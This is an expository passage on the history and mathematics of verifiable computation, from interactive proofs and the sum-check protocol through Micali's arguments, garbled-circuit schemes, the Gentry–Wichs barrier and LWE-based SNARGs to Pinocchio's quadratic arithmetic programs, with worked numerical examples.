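For several years most theorists expected interaction to add little. You can prove that a map's regions can be coloured with three colours, so that neighbours always differ, by showing the colouring. Nobody knows how to give a short written proof for every map that has no such colouring. In *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) found interactive proofs for statements that no solution exists by turning them into claims about polynomials. *Lecture Notes 22*, from a course on complexity theory, dates their result to 13 December 1989 and its extension by Adi Shamir to 26 December.

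Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that the statements with interactive proofs (IP) are exactly those that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE). One such statement is that the first player can force a win in a board game that ends within a reasonable number of moves. A written proof might have to list an astronomical number of variations, but a prover with unlimited computing power could convince a client with an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

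These proofs require more computation than any real worker could do. The worker has to combine the values of a polynomial over all settings of its variables to 0 or 1, and 100 variables have about 10³⁰ settings. In *Computationally Sound Proofs*, Micali (2000) calls the general protocol "extremely wasteful of prover resources". Allowing the client polynomial time was also too generous, because most jobs that people send to a server take polynomial time, so the client could do them itself.

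### The sum-check protocol

The protocol at the heart of these results is simple, and many of the practical systems of the 2020s still use it. Let g be a polynomial in m variables over a finite field F, with degree at most d in each variable. The worker claims that

$$\sum_{x_1\in\{0,1\}}\cdots\sum_{x_m\in\{0,1\}}g(x_1,\dots,x_m)=\beta.$$

The sum has $2^m$ terms. The client is able to evaluate g at one point but does not want to do it $2^m$ times.

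1. The worker leaves x₁ open as a variable X, adds up over all the other variables, and sends the resulting polynomial g₁(X). The client checks that its degree is at most d and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = β. It then picks a random r₁ from F and sends it.
2. In each later round i, the worker fixes the earlier variables at r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, leaves xᵢ open, adds up over the rest and sends gᵢ. The client checks the degree and that gᵢ(0) + gᵢ(1) = gᵢ₋₁(rᵢ₋₁), and then picks and sends a random rᵢ.
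3. After round m, the client evaluates g itself at the point (r₁, …, rₘ) and accepts only if the result equals gₘ(rₘ).

Take g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂ + 3 modulo 101. Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 3, 3, 5 and 6, so an honest worker claims the sum 17. In the first round it sends

$$g_1(X)=g(X,0)+g(X,1)=(2X+3)+(3X+3)=5X+6.$$

The client checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 6 + 11 = 17. It picks the challenge 10 and computes g₁(10) = 56. This reduces the claim about four terms to a claim about two, that g(10,0) + g(10,1) = 56. The worker sends g₂(Y) = g(10, Y) = 23 + 10Y, and the client checks that 23 + 33 = 56. It picks the challenge 7 and computes g₂(7) = 93. Finally, the client computes g(10,7) = 20 + 70 + 3 = 93 and accepts.

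Now suppose the worker claims 18. It cannot send 5X + 6, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 17, so it must send another polynomial of degree 1, say 6X + 6. Two different straight lines agree in at most one point, which here is X = 0. If the client picks 0, the remaining claim is true and the worker can be honest from then on. For any other challenge, the claim stays false. With the challenge 10, the worker is committed to 66 instead of 56. In the second round it again needs a false line, say 23 + 20Y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 66. This line agrees with the true one only at Y = 0. At the challenge 7 it gives 163, which is 62 modulo 101, and the client rejects because g(10,7) is 93.

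Whatever lines the worker chooses, at most one of the 101 possible challenges in each round fails to expose the error, so the verifier accepts the false sum with probability at most 2/101. The general bound is md/|F|. With the prime $2^{61}-1$ in place of 101, the same worker's chance of success is less than one in a quintillion.

As in Freivalds's check, the worker must not know a challenge in advance. If it knew that the first challenge would be 10, it could send 90X + 65. Modulo 101, this line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 18, and its value at 10 is 56, the true value.

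The protocol saves the client no work with two variables, but with 30 the sum has over a billion terms, and the client only has to check 30 short polynomials and evaluate g once. The worker still has to add up all the terms, but it has to do that anyway if its job is to compute the sum.

### Checking a circuit layer by layer

The remaining difficulty was to apply sum-check to an ordinary computation without first turning it into an enormous sum. In *Delegating Computation*, presented in 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed how to do this for a large class of computations. The subtitle, "interactive proofs for muggles", uses J. K. Rowling's word for people without magic because an honest worker no longer needs Merlin's unlimited computing power.

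The client and the worker represent the computation as an *arithmetic circuit*, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers in a finite field. The gates are arranged in layers, with the inputs at the bottom and the output at the top, and each layer takes its numbers from the one below. The worker makes a claim about the output. The client reduces this claim to one about the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer until it has a claim about the input, which it can check itself.

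A circuit with three gates shows one such reduction, again modulo 101. The inputs are 1, 2, 1 and 4. Two gates compute 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 4 = 5, and a third multiplies these to give 15. The worker encodes the middle layer as the straight line V with V(0) = 3 and V(1) = 5, which is V(t) = 3 + 2t, and sends it. The client checks that V(0) · V(1) = 15 and picks a random point, say t = 4, where the line's value is 11. One claim is left, that V(4) = 11. Every line satisfies V(t) = (1 − t)V(0) + tV(1), so the client can check this claim from the inputs:

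$$V(4)=-3\cdot(1+2)+4\cdot(1+4)=11.$$

A worker who claims that the output is 16 needs a line whose values at 0 and 1 multiply to 16, such as 2 + 6t. This line crosses the true one only at t = 76. At t = 4 it gives 26, so the client rejects the claim.

Real layers have millions of gates. The protocol numbers the gates in binary and encodes a layer as a polynomial with one variable for each binary digit. The final sum in the example, which had one term for each gate in the layer, is now too long for the client, so the client has the worker prove it by sum-check. In the simplified form that later accounts use, with layers counted from the output downwards, the claim about layer i is

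$$V_i(z)=\sum_{b,c}\Bigl[\text{add}_i(z,b,c)\bigl(V_{i+1}(b)+V_{i+1}(c)\bigr)+\text{mult}_i(z,b,c)\,V_{i+1}(b)\,V_{i+1}(c)\Bigr].$$

Here b and c run over the binary labels of the gates one layer down. When z is a label too, addᵢ(z, b, c) is 1 if gate z adds the values of gates b and c, and 0 otherwise. The function multᵢ does the same for multiplication. Both are polynomials, so they are also defined when z, b and c are not labels.

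At the end of sum-check, the client evaluates the expression in the square brackets at a single random point, which requires the values of Vᵢ₊₁ at two places, b and c. Checking these values separately would double the number of claims at every layer, so the worker sends a one-variable polynomial that gives the values of Vᵢ₊₁ along the straight line through b and c. The client checks the two values against this polynomial and keeps a single claim, about the value of Vᵢ₊₁ at a random point on the line. (In the small example, V itself was that line.) This way of combining two claims into one goes back to Lund and colleagues.

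For a circuit with S gates in d layers and an input of length n, the client's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S. If each of 100 layers has 2³⁰ gates, about a billion, sum-check in the form above takes 60 rounds per layer. The client then takes part in roughly 6,000 short rounds, while the worker evaluates about 100 billion gates. The honest worker's total time is polynomial in S, which is a vast improvement on Merlin's unbounded computing power. The result was not yet practical, because even S² steps would be 10¹⁸ for a billion gates.

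The protocol suits wide, shallow computations, which many processors could finish quickly in parallel, such as matrix multiplication. It is a poor fit for long chains of steps in which each step needs the previous result. If a program applies a hash function to its own output a billion times, the circuit has at least a billion layers, and the client saves no work.

The circuit's wiring also has to be regular. The client must evaluate addᵢ and multᵢ at random points without reading the whole circuit, because reading it would take as long as running it. In the full version of their paper, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) require the circuit to be "log-space uniform", meaning that a program with very little memory can print it out. For an irregular circuit, the client can do the slow evaluations before it knows the input. But reusing the results destroys soundness, so the client must repeat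 the evaluations for each new input.

Soundness holds even against a worker with unlimited computing power, so it needs no cryptographic assumptions, but this also limits which computations the method can cover. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2018) surveys proofs with a polynomial-time worker and an almost linear-time client. Every problem with such a proof can be solved using memory almost linear in the size of the input, because a machine could go through all the possible conversations one by one and compute the client's chance of accepting. In 2016 Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum found proofs for polynomial-time computations that use little memory, including deep ones. But a computation that needs far more memory than its input takes up can't be checked this way unless the client assumes some limit on the worker.

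### Proofs that a client can sample

Another branch of the theory had already shown how much such an assumption makes possible. "Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time", by Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy, rewrites a proof in a longer form, called a *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP), that a client can check by reading it in a few random places. A correct PCP of a true statement always passes. If the statement is false, any string the worker offers fails with probability at least one half, so k independent checks reduce the chance of accepting a false statement to at most $2^{-k}$.

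To produce the longer form, the worker encodes a log of the computation in low-degree polynomials, which amplify any error, as they did for the tables. At first, the number of bits the verifier had to read grew slowly with the length of the proof. The PCP theorem later reduced that number to a constant, a result Apon places alongside IP = PSPACE in *Lecture 26*.

Micali explains why a PCP does not by itself help a remote client. The string is longer than the original proof, so it takes longer to receive. If the client instead leaves the string with the worker and asks for single bits, a dishonest worker can pass every time without having a string, by waiting for each question and making up an answer that fits.

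### Committing to a proof with a hash tree

Kilian (1992), in *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments*, solved this by making the worker commit to the whole PCP before the client asks anything. The commitment uses a *hash tree*, which Ralph Merkle invented. The worker cuts the PCP into blocks, hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, is left. The worker then sends the root, which is a few dozen bytes long.

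Suppose there are eight blocks, numbered 0 to 7, and the client asks for block 3. The worker sends it with three other values: block 2, the hash of blocks 0 and 1, and the combined hash of blocks 4 to 7. The client hashes blocks 2 and 3 together, then hashes the value for blocks 0 and 1 with the result. It hashes that with the value for blocks 4 to 7 and compares the final hash with the root. To pass off a different block 3, the worker would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The number of extra values grows only with the logarithm of the number of blocks. For a billion blocks and a 32-byte hash, each answer comes with 30 values, or about a kilobyte.

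The exchange takes four messages. The client names a hash function, the worker sends the root, the client sends randomly chosen places, and the worker opens the blocks at those places.

Kilian's protocol is an *argument*, which is sound only against workers with limited computing power, whereas a proof in the sense of Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff is sound against every worker. A worker with unlimited computing power could find two inputs with the same hash and change its answers after seeing the questions.

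This restriction matters little in practice because, as Micali observes, no worker in our universe will ever carry out $2^{1000}$ steps. He also noticed that arguments, oddly, let a limited worker convince a client of more than an unlimited one can, because the client can believe a weaker worker in situations where a stronger one might be cheating.

### Removing the interaction

Kilian's worker had to start from a short certificate, such as a map's colouring, and many computations have none. Micali, who first presented his version in 1994, used a record of the computation itself instead. The worker runs program M on input x for t steps, records every state of the machine, turns the record into a PCP, and builds the hash tree. This works for programs of any depth, and the client's effort grows only with a power of log t.

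Micali also reduced the exchange to a single message by using the *Fiat–Shamir transform*, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had devised in 1986 for digital signatures. The worker generates the client's random questions itself by hashing the statement together with the root of the tree. It then answers them and sends everything at once. The client repeats the hash to confirm the questions, then checks the answers. Anyone else can do the same, even years later, without contacting the worker.

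The transform applies to any protocol in which the client sends only random numbers. In the sum-check example, the worker would hash g, the claimed sum and its first polynomial, and reduce the result modulo 101 to get the first challenge. To get the second, it would hash all of that together with the second polynomial. The forged line 90X + 65 no longer helps the worker, because it passes only if the challenge is 10, and the challenge now depends on the line. The transform does not work for the protocol about squares, because the client's coin has to stay secret.

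Using a hash function to generate the challenges gives a dishonest worker an advantage. A live client can refuse to deal with the worker after one failure, but with a hash function the worker can privately try one false message after another until it gets a challenge that lets it cheat. Modulo 101, about a hundred tries should be enough. A non-interactive argument therefore needs a far smaller error probability than an interactive one. If each try succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$, a worker that makes a billion tries a second can expect to need about 10²² years.

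Micali's security proof treats the hash function as a *random oracle*, an imaginary function that returns a truly random output for each new input and the same output whenever that input is repeated. A real hash function is a short public program, so relying on the proof in practice requires the further assumption that such a program can safely replace the oracle. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum cite several results that make this assumption "highly questionable" as a general principle. The transform nevertheless became standard, and attackers later found both careless uses of it and deeper flaws.

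For shallow circuits, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum could avoid the random oracle by using a conversion by Yael Kalai and Ran Raz. The conversion relies on *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for fetching one entry from a database without revealing which. For each of its turns, the worker builds a table of its replies to every challenge the client might have sent. The client fetches the reply that matches its actual challenge, and the worker cannot tailor its answers because it never learns which reply was fetched. The tables stay small enough because each reply in the layer-by-layer protocol depends only on the last few random bits from the client. The client can send all its hidden requests in one message, even before it has chosen the input, and the worker answers in one message. However, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum do not claim that the protocol is sound if the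 client uses the same requests twice.

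## Non-interactive verifiable computing, 2009 to 2012

In November 2009 Gennaro and colleagues posted a scheme that works for functions of any depth. The client prepares once for a function and can then send any number of inputs, choosing each as needed. For each input, the client sends one message and the worker sends one back. Their paper introduced and formally defined the term "verifiable computation".

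### Four algorithms and a game

A verifiable computation scheme has four algorithms:

- *Key generation* takes F and produces a public key, which the worker uses to compute F, and a secret key, which the client keeps.
- *Problem generation* uses the secret key to turn an input x into an encoded input for the worker and a secret value that the client keeps for decoding.
- *Compute* is the worker's part. It turns the encoded input into an encoded output.
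- *Verify* uses the client's secrets to turn the encoded output into F(x), or rejects it.

Security is defined by a game. The worker receives the public key, picks an input and sees its encoding, and repeats this for as many rounds as its running time allows. It then submits an encoded output for one of these inputs, x, and wins if the client accepts a value other than F(x). The scheme is secure if every worker that runs in polynomial time has only a negligible chance of winning. In this game, the worker never finds out whether the client accepted an answer.

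The definition also limits the client's work. If computing F(x) takes time T, problem generation and verification together must take a fraction of T that shrinks towards zero as T grows. Key generation is exempt because the client does it only once. If it takes as long as five runs of F, and each input then takes the client 1% of a run, the client saves time overall from the sixth input onwards. Parno's doctoral thesis, *Trust Extension as a Mechanism for Secure Code Execution on Commodity Computers*, which includes this work, gives a military example in which a trusted server inside a base does the preparation for a portable device that then relies on untrusted servers in the field.

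Some functions meet the limit without a scheme. For example, a client can check a matrix product with Freivalds's algorithm. But if F only determines whether a number has a factor in a given range, the worker returns just yes or no, which gives the client nothing to check.

### A garbled AND gate

The construction starts from a method that Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s so that two people could compute a function of their secret data without showing each other the data. The function is written as a circuit of gates that work on single bits. For each wire, the client picks two random strings, called *labels*, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. Take a single AND gate with input wires a and b and output wire z, and let the labels be four-digit numbers:

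| Wire | Label for 0 | Label for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4182 | 7730 |
| b | 1659 | 9024 |
| z | 3317 | 8846 |

For each row of the gate's truth table, the client encrypts the correct output label twice, using the two input labels as keys:

| a | b | a AND b | What the client encrypts | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3317 | 4182 and 1659 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3317 | 4182 and 9024 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3317 | 7730 and 1659 |
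| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8846 | 7730 and 9024 |

The client shuffles the four ciphertexts, which together form the *garbled* gate, and gives them to the worker. To have the worker compute 1 AND 0, the client sends the keys 7730 and 1659. The worker tries these keys on all four ciphertexts. The encryption method lets it recognize a key that does not fit, so it finds the one ciphertext that opens and gets 3317. In a larger circuit, 3317 would be a key for the next gate. Here it is the output, which the client looks up to get 0.

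The output label is also the proof. To make the client accept 1, the worker would have to return 8846, but its only copy of 8846 is encrypted under 9024, a key it never received. Its chance of guessing 8846 is one in 10,000 here, and would be one in $2^{128}$ with 128-bit labels.

A garbled circuit is safe for only one input. Suppose the client next wants 1 AND 1 and sends 7730 and 9024. The correct output label is 8846, but the worker still has 3317 from the first run and can return that instead, which the client will read as 0. The client could garble the circuit again for each input, but that takes as much work as computing F.

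### Running the garbled circuit under encryption

The remedy was also new in 2009. Craig Gentry, one of the paper's three authors, had just found the first *fully homomorphic encryption* scheme, which allows anyone to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Given an encryption of x and any circuit, one can produce an encryption of the circuit's output on x. The combined scheme works as follows:

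1. The client garbles the circuit for F once. The garbled gates are the public key, and the labels are the secret key.
2. For each input, the client generates a new key pair for the homomorphic scheme. It encrypts the labels that stand for the bits of x and sends them with the new public key.
3. The worker encrypts the garbled gates under the same public key and evaluates the garbled circuit inside the encryption. It cannot see which of a gate's four ciphertexts opens. So for each one it computes an encrypted 1 if the keys fit and an encrypted 0 if they do not, multiplies this by the result of decrypting with those keys, and adds up the four products. The sum is an encryption of the correct label.
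4. The client decrypts the output labels and looks them up. If any of them is neither of the two labels for its wire, the client rejects.

The worker now handles the labels for many inputs only in encrypted form. It can keep Monday's encrypted 3317, but that label was encrypted under Monday's key, and the client uses a different key to decrypt on Tuesday.

The security proof shows that a worker who could cheat in this scheme could also cheat against a garbled circuit that the client uses only once. Suppose a worker cheats successfully with probability ε after seeing ℓ encoded inputs. An attacker with a single-use circuit can run this worker, guess which input it will cheat on, and supply real labels for that input and encrypted random strings for the others. If the encryption is secure, the worker behaves as before, so the attacker succeeds with probability about ε/ℓ. Since nobody can cheat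 against the single-use circuit with more than negligible probability, ε must be negligible too. The scheme's soundness therefore depends on the secrecy of the encryption, as Chung, Kalai and Vadhan (2010) point out in *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. The encryption also hides x and F(x) from the worker.

Bellare, Hoang and Rogaway later found a gap in the argument. The standard security proof for garbled circuits assumes that the input does not depend on the garbled circuit, but in the security game the worker sees the garbled circuit before choosing the inputs. The gap is not an attack on the scheme, but closing it requires a garbling method with a stronger guarantee than the usual one.

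For a circuit with |C| gates, n input bits and m output bits, setup and the worker's computation each take time of order |C|, preparing an input takes order n, and checking takes order m. With a billion gates, a 1,000-bit input and a 100-bit output, the client creates four billion ciphertexts once, then encrypts 1,000 labels and decrypts 100 for each input. The constant factors are very large, because for every gate the worker has to run a whole decryption algorithm inside a homomorphic scheme that was itself extremely slow. *Pinocchio*, a 2013 system built on different mathematics, reduced checking times by five to seven orders of magnitude compared with earlier work.

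### When the worker learns the verdict

In this scheme, only the holder of the secret key can check an answer, which is called *designated* verification. If a client refuses to pay and says the answer was wrong, the worker cannot convince anyone else that it was right.

A worse problem arises if the worker learns whether the client accepted. To find the first bit of an input label, the worker computes the correct output label and then, still under encryption, flips the output label's first bit if the input label's first bit is 1. The client accepts if the input label's bit is 0 and rejects if it is 1. Learning a 128-bit label takes 128 such runs, on inputs that use the same label. A worker that has learned the output labels this way can encrypt any of them under the next public key without computing F.

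The client can keep its verdicts secret, but that is hard if it pays only for correct answers. It can also garble a new circuit after every rejection, since the scheme remains provably secure until the first one, but a hostile worker can then force it to repeat the computationally intensive setup many times. Parno reports that the inventors could not prove that the scheme tolerates, say, ten rejections, even though ten leaked bits would leave most of a 128-bit label unknown. For a volunteer-computing project, Parno's thesis suggests garbling a new circuit each morning and telling the workers about rejections only in the evening.

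Chung and colleagues reduced the work of setup enough that the client could repeat it. They mixed real inputs with decoys whose answers the client already knows. In the simplest version, the client computes F(r) in advance for a random r, then later sends r and the real input x in random order. If x comes from the same distribution as r, a worker who falsifies one answer has only an even chance of choosing the answer for x rather than the decoy.

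Most inputs are not random, so the client encrypts x homomorphically and has the worker compute F under the encryption. The decoys are now encryptions of zero, which the worker cannot distinguish from encryptions of x. To reduce the error, the client can send 20 separate encryptions of x and 20 decoys. It accepts only if every decoy's answer is right and all the answers for x agree. To go undetected, a cheating worker has to falsify exactly the 20 real ones, and there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 items out of 40. Another layer of encryption around the whole exchange hides the decoys so the client can reuse them.

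This removes the huge public key, but the client still has to compute the decoys' answers. In the second scheme of Chung and colleagues, a worker computes those answers too, and the client checks them with a four-message argument of the kind Kilian invented. The client's setup time then grows only with a power of log T, so starting again after a rejection is practical and the client has no reason to hide its verdicts.

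### Checking in public

In 2012 Parno, Mariana Raykova and Vinod Vaikuntanathan found a way for anyone to check the answers. They used *attribute-based encryption*, in which the sender attaches a value x to a ciphertext, and a key made for a function F decrypts the ciphertext only if F(x) = 1. Cryptographers had developed this kind of encryption to control who may read which files. In the 2012 talk *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computation*, Parno called its connection with checking computations "somewhat surprising".

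Let F give a yes-or-no answer. The client sets up two such encryption systems and gives the worker a key for F in the first and a key for "not F" in the second. To ask about x, the client picks two random strings and encrypts one in each system, with x attached. It also publishes a cryptographic hash of each string. If F(x) = 1, the worker can decrypt only the first string, and if F(x) = 0, only the second. The worker returns the string it decrypted, and anybody can hash this string and compare the result with the published hashes.

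Encrypting needs no secret key, so other people can also send inputs to the worker. The worker learns nothing new from a rejection because it could have run the same check itself. However, the input x is no longer hidden from the worker, and each pair of strings yields only one bit of output. The attribute-based schemes known in 2012 also handled only a restricted class of functions.

### The Gentry–Wichs barrier

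In all these schemes, the client first has to encode the input. Ideally, the worker could prove any statement by sending a single short message that anyone could check. Such a message is called a *SNARG*, a succinct non-interactive argument. Researchers wanted SNARGs for all of *NP*, the class of statements with a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. NP includes the statement that a given map can be coloured with three colours, and the statement that some data matching a given commitment makes a program output y. Micali's argument is a SNARG for all of NP, but its security proof relies on a random oracle.

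Gentry and Wichs explain in *Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions* (2010) why nobody had found a better proof. An assumption is *falsifiable* if one can express it as a game in which an efficient referee can tell whether the attacker has won. The assumption that factoring is hard is falsifiable because the referee can multiply two large random primes and check whether the attacker finds them. Nearly all common cryptographic assumptions are falsifiable, but some, including *knowledge assumptions*, are not. These are assumptions that anyone who can produce a certain kind of number must know how it was made, and no referee can test what an attacker knows.

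To prove a scheme secure, cryptographers usually give a *reduction*, an efficient procedure that uses any successful cheater to win the assumption's game. The reduction is *black-box* if it uses only the cheater's messages and not its inner workings. Gentry and Wichs proved that no black-box reduction can base a SNARG for NP on a falsifiable assumption, unless the assumption is false anyway. (The result itself relies on the existence of sufficiently hard problems.)

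Gentry and Wichs's proof compares two imaginary workers. The honest worker picks a true statement along with its certificate and produces a valid proof in a reasonable time. The cheater, who has unlimited computing power, picks a false statement and searches for a fake proof. Cryptography supplies true and false statements that no efficient algorithm can tell apart. Gentry and Wichs show that if proofs are short enough, the cheater can find a fake proof that is still hard to tell from a valid one, even when seen together with its statement. A reduction is an efficient algorithm that uses a cheater to break a cryptographic assumption. Because it is efficient, it cannot tell the two workers apart, so if it breaks the assumption with the cheater's help, it also does so with the honest worker's. The honest worker is an ordinary program, so the two together would break the assumption without any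 cheater.

The barrier holds even if only a key holder can check the proofs, and even if the proofs are only slightly shorter than the certificates. It does not show that SNARGs for NP are insecure or impossible. It also leaves room for reductions that are not black-box and for proofs of *non-adaptive* soundness, which covers only workers who choose the false statement before they see the scheme's public parameters. A black-box proof of full, adaptive soundness still needs a random oracle, a knowledge assumption or something equally unusual.

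### Proofs for polynomial-time programs

A client who sends a server an ordinary program and a known input does not need a proof system that handles all of NP. According to the lecture slides *SNARGs via Prop Proofs*, the barrier applies only to proofs much shorter than log T, where T is the time needed to decide the statement without help. For a statement with a 1,000-bit certificate, trying every certificate could take $2^{1000}$ steps, so the barrier covers proofs much shorter than 1,000 bits. For a program that runs for a trillion steps, log T is only about 40, so the barrier does not rule out a proof of several thousand bits, which is still very short compared with the program's running time.

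Kalai, Raz and Rothblum took advantage of this in 2014 with a two-message argument that only the key holder could check. Paneth and Rothblum, in *Publicly Verifiable Non-Interactive Arguments for Delegating Computation* (2014), gave an argument that anyone could check, under a falsifiable assumption. But the assumption concerned graded encodings, a tool that cryptographers had introduced only two years earlier.

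The more trusted alternative is *learning with errors* (LWE), the assumption that nobody can efficiently recover a list of secret numbers from many linear equations that are each slightly wrong. In *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations and PPAD Hardness from Sub-Exponential LWE*, Jawale, Kalai and colleagues used a strong form of LWE to choose hash functions that make the Fiat–Shamir transform provably sound for sum-check and for the layer-by-layer protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. This removed the need for a random oracle, but the proof still grew with the depth of the circuit.

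*SNARGs for P from LWE* (Choudhuri, Jain and Jin, 2021) then covered every deterministic polynomial-time computation under the standard LWE assumption. The worker commits to the machine's state after each of the T steps. It then gives a *batch argument*, a single short proof of many small statements, to show that each state follows from the one before. The proof's length and checking time grow only as a power of log T. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) extends such proofs to programs that query an outside source, such as a database, while they run. If the source signs each question along with its answer, the client can check the whole run without contacting the source.

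Nobody had yet constructed a SNARG for NP from LWE alone, which *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) calls the "holy grail". Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev thought they had, until Google's Gemini model found that their definition required perfect consistency but their construction achieved only statistical consistency. Their revised paper, *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (2025), replaces Micali's random oracle with a real hash function but assumes a special kind of commitment in addition to LWE. It also notes that with some commitment schemes, Micali's construction is unsound whatever the hash function.

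Another approach is to accept non-adaptive soundness. *SNARGs under LWE via Propositional Proofs* (Jin, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) assumes only LWE, but its method covers only NP problems in which every false statement has a proof in propositional logic that it is false. The public parameters grow with the memory needed to check that proof. Chen and Jin found in *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS* (2026) that a version of the barrier returns for non-adaptive soundness if the public parameters must be much shorter than the certificate. Their result covers a narrower class of reductions than the original, but that class includes the reductions behind all known SNARGs based on the ordinary forms of standard assumptions. *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems* (Hsieh, Jain and colleagues) covers all of NP by combining LWE and other standard assumptions with a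 new assumption from logic, that a certain weak theory of arithmetic cannot prove particular theorems about how hard other statements are to prove.

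## Pinocchio, 2013

A designer who accepts a knowledge assumption can get past the Gentry–Wichs barrier and build a short proof that anyone can check. Gennaro, Gentry and colleagues did this in *Quadratic Span Programs and Succinct NIZKs without PCPs*, first posted in 2012. Their proofs are *SNARKs*, succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge. Unlike a SNARG, a SNARK guarantees that a worker who produces an accepted proof knows the data that make the statement true, not merely that such data exist.

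Three of the four authors then joined Jon Howell of Microsoft Research to turn the idea into working software. Pinocchio's tools take a function written in C and produce the programs that generate the keys, create the proofs and check them. A proof is 288 bytes long whatever the computation, and a laptop usually checked one in about 10 milliseconds. *Pinocchio* won a best paper award at the 2013 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

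### From C to a circuit

Pinocchio's compiler translates the C program into an arithmetic circuit over a prime field with about $2^{254}$ elements. A circuit has no memory and no jumps, so the compiler writes out every pass of every loop and copies a function's body to each place that calls it. For an "if", the circuit computes both branches and selects one with the expression bx + (1 − b)y, which equals x when b is 1 and y when b is 0.

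Comparisons are harder because a finite field has no order. Modulo 101, for example, 100 is the same number as −1, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is larger than 1. The compiler therefore uses a *split gate*, which breaks a number a into binary digits. The worker supplies the digits a₁, a₂, …, and the circuit enforces two conditions:

$$a_j(1-a_j)=0\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad a_1+2a_2+4a_3+8a_4+\dots=a.$$

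The equation on the left allows only 0 and 1. For a = 13, the digits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, since 1 + 4 + 8 = 13. Once the circuit has digits, each logical operation takes one multiplication: "a and b" is ab, and "a or b" is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). But comparing two 32-bit numbers takes more than 30 multiplications, while a processor does it in a single instruction.

For some tests, the worker can greatly reduce the number of multiplications in the circuit by supplying an extra number. To set Y to 1 if X is not zero and to 0 if it is, the worker supplies a number M, and the circuit enforces XM = Y and (1 − Y)X = 0. If X = 0, the first equation forces Y to be 0. If X = 7, the second forces Y to be 1, and the worker can then satisfy the first only with M = 1/7, which is 29 modulo 101. Computing an inverse inside the circuit would take hundreds of multiplications in a field the size of Pinocchio's,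 but checking the worker's answer takes only two.

### From a circuit to one polynomial identity

*Pinocchio* illustrates the next step with a circuit that has four inputs and two multiplication gates:

$$c_5=c_3\cdot c_4,\qquad c_6=(c_1+c_2)\cdot c_5.$$

With inputs 2, 3, 3 and 4, the internal wire c₅ carries 12 and the output c₆ is 60. A client could check the two gates' equations one by one, but for a million gates that would take as long as running the program. The encoding combines all the gates into one equation between polynomials.

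Each multiplication gate gets a point of its own, here 0 for the gate that computes c₅ and 1 for the gate that computes c₆. The worker then forms three polynomials. At each gate's point, v equals the gate's left input, w its right input and y its output. So v(0) = 3 and v(1) = 2 + 3 = 5, and the line through these values is 3 + 2x. In the same way,

$$v=3+2x,\qquad w=4+8x,\qquad y=12+48x.$$

A gate is correct if left times right equals output, which means that vw − y is zero at the gate's point. Both gates are therefore correct exactly when vw − y has roots at 0 and 1, or in other words when t = x(x − 1) divides it. Multiplying out gives

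$$vw-y=(12+32x+16x^2)-(12+48x)=16x^2-16x=16\,x(x-1),$$

so t divides it, and the quotient h is 16.

If the worker claims that the output is 61, y becomes 12 + 49x. Then vw − y = 16x(x − 1) − x, and the remainder −x shows that some gate is wrong.

Instead of doing this division, the client can test the identity vw − y = ht at a single random point. At x = 5, an honest worker's polynomials give 13 · 44 − 252 = 320, and ht is 16 · 20 = 320. With the false output, the left side is 315. A dishonest worker may submit some other h, but any h it chooses before it knows the point leaves the two sides as different polynomials. For a circuit with d multiplication gates, they agree at no more than 2d points, so with a million gates, the false output would pass at no more than two million points out of $2^{254}$.

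So far, v, w and y depend on the inputs. To prepare them in advance, one gives each wire its own three polynomials, which record where the wire is plugged in:

| Wire | Left input (vₖ) | Right input (wₖ) | Output (yₖ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | x | 0 | 0 |
| c₂ | x | 0 | 0 |
| c₃ | 1 − x | 0 | 0 |
| c₄ | 0 | 1 − x | 0 |
| c₅ | 0 | x | 1 − x |
| c₆ | 0 | 0 | x |

The polynomial x equals 1 at the point 1 and 0 at the point 0, and 1 − x has these values reversed. Wire c₅, for instance, leaves the gate at 0 and enters the gate at 1 on the right. To get v, the worker multiplies each vₖ by the value on its wire and adds the results: 2x + 3x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + 2x.

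These three sets of polynomials, together with t, form a *quadratic arithmetic program*. In general, such a program computes a function F if the following holds. Some numbers are a correct set of inputs and outputs of F exactly when there are values for the remaining wires such that t divides

$$p(x)=\Bigl(\sum_k c_k v_k(x)\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_k c_k w_k(x)\Bigr)-\sum_k c_k y_k(x).$$

(The full definition adds a fixed polynomial to each sum for constants.) Gennaro and colleagues prove that every arithmetic circuit has such an encoding, whose size is the circuit's number of inputs plus its number of multiplication gates. Additions and multiplications by constants don't increase the size, because they are included in the sums, as c₁ + c₂ is in the table.

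### Hiding the test point

As in sum-check, the worker must not know the test point in advance. Pinocchio fixes one secret point s in a setup phase and publishes values that let the worker compute at s without knowing it.

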